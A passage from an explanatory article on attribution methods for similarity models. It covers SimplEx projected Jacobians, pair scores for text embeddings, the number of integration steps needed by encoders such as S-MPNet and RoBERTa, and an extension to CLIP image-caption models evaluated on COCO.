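Dividing the totals by 17, the squared length of the test example's shift, gives the earlier projected Jacobians, 12/17 and 7/17. This holds in general because the kₘ sum to h − h₀. SimplEx could therefore show which part of a test image a corpus pixel corresponds to. Two MNIST images would have 784 × 784, or 614,656, pair scores, so a user would have to select a region in one image and view its scores in the other.

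For texts, the baseline is a sequence of padding tokens, the blank symbols that fill unused space in a model's input. So that the pair scores would add up exactly to the model's predicted similarity, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó subtracted the baseline's vector from every text's vector, replaced the cosine with the dot product and trained the model further with these changes. The best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings (on a scale where 100 is perfect), compared with 87.6 for its standard version. The gap was larger for a model without earlier training on sentence similarity, which reached 77.7 compared with 86.1.

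They also checked how much of a prediction the highest scores explain. The scores of the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the predicted similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points. Scores of opposite sign cancel, so a few highlighted words can give a misleading picture of the total. Projected Jacobians can also be negative, and the same check on MNIST would show how many pixels a user has to look at.

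### How many steps larger models need

Because of completeness, the difference between the sum of the pair scores and the predicted similarity measures the numerical error. In the S-MPNet model, the number of steps needed depended strongly on which layer the scores referred to.

| Model | Layer that receives the scores | Steps | Average error ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
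| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet | Shallower layers | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
| RoBERTa | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

Higher-numbered layers are closer to the output, so less of the network lies between them and the similarity score. But depth alone does not explain the differences, because RoBERTa has as many layers as S-MPNet and its error had started to converge even at the input. Scores for all layers of the smaller S-distillRoBERTa converged with few steps.

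On MNIST, 200 steps were enough, and the network's design probably helps. If the network had only weights, ReLU units and max-pooling, with no biases, dimming an image would scale every hidden value by the same factor. The derivatives would then be the same along the line from black to the image, and one step would be enough. With biases, the derivatives change only where a unit switches on or off or max-pooling selects a different value. The language models have no comparable property.

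A user therefore can't assume that 200 steps are enough for a larger encoder. With 500 corpus examples, 2,500 steps would take 1.25 million gradient evaluations per test example, compared with 100,000 on MNIST, and might still not be enough. The completeness check for each corpus example is useful here, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If one feature's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the sum is still correct. A user should therefore also increase the number of steps until the scores stop changing.

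Evaluating the derivatives at the middle of each step might reduce the number of steps needed. SimplEx and the text method both evaluate them at the end, which caused the small error in the earlier example (2.01 instead of 2). Using the middle would give exactly 2. The gain would be smaller for encoders with many kinks, but the change requires no extra computation.

Pair scores need more computation than projected Jacobians for the same number of steps. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, each step of a pair score takes two backward passes per dimension of the text vector, one for each text. With 768 dimensions, a common size, that is 1,536 passes per step, compared with one per corpus example in SimplEx.

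Stopping at an intermediate layer, as in the layer 9 scores, is one way to reduce computation. But each token's representation at that layer already contains information from the surrounding words, so a high score may not be due to the word in that position.

### Unmodified models and images with captions

A 2024 version of the text method works on existing models without further training. According to the same survey, its scores correlate sufficiently with those of the exact version but don't add up exactly to the similarity. The baseline can contribute to the similarity, and this version treats that contribution as negligible.

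In the small encoder, this would be a serious mistake with the average patient (1, 0) as the baseline. The similarity between the corpus and test representations is (4, 3) · (4, 1) = 19. The pair scores add up to the dot product of the shifts, (3, 2) · (3, 0) = 9, so the approximation misses more than half of the similarity. SimplEx avoids this problem because it explains the shift from the baseline, not the similarity itself.

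The survey recommends the exact version when users need to know how trustworthy an explanation is. It also warns that no method for explaining similarity is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggests treating the results of different methods as separate pieces of evidence.

Moeller and colleagues extended the approximate version to CLIP's image and caption encoders. They used 50 steps, with a black image and padding tokens as baselines. To keep the calculation manageable, they scored the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder instead of pixels and words.

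They tested whether the scores link an object named in a caption to the right part of the photograph. For OpenAI's CLIP model on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the best comparison method. They also removed image patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the similarity curve, where lower is better. The area was 16.3 for their method and 20.5 for a random order.

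Results also varied between models when the attribution method and kind of baseline were the same. In OpenAI's model, a median of 72.3% of the positive scores fell inside the object's box. The figure was 49.4% in a model with the same architecture trained on LAION, a different collection of web images. Further training on COCO raised it to 71.1%, although the model was not trained to locate objects. A poor heat map can therefore come from the model as well as the attribution method, so results from one MNIST network may not apply to another encoder.

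Moeller and colleagues also tested the scores without corrupting any inputs. They replaced one object in a caption with another plausible one and checked whether the score linking the object's name to its place in the image fell. In a small set of COCO captions that they had edited by hand, this score and the similarity between caption and image each fell in about 95% of cases. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89% of cases but the score in only 74%, so the scores did not always locate the mismatch.

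A similar test would suit SimplEx's patient records. One could change a corpus patient's tumour stage to another realistic value and measure how far this moves the patient's representation along the shift towards the test patient. The resulting change in the projected Jacobian for tumour stage should predict that movement. Repeating the test with several baselines would show which one gives the most accurate predictions.
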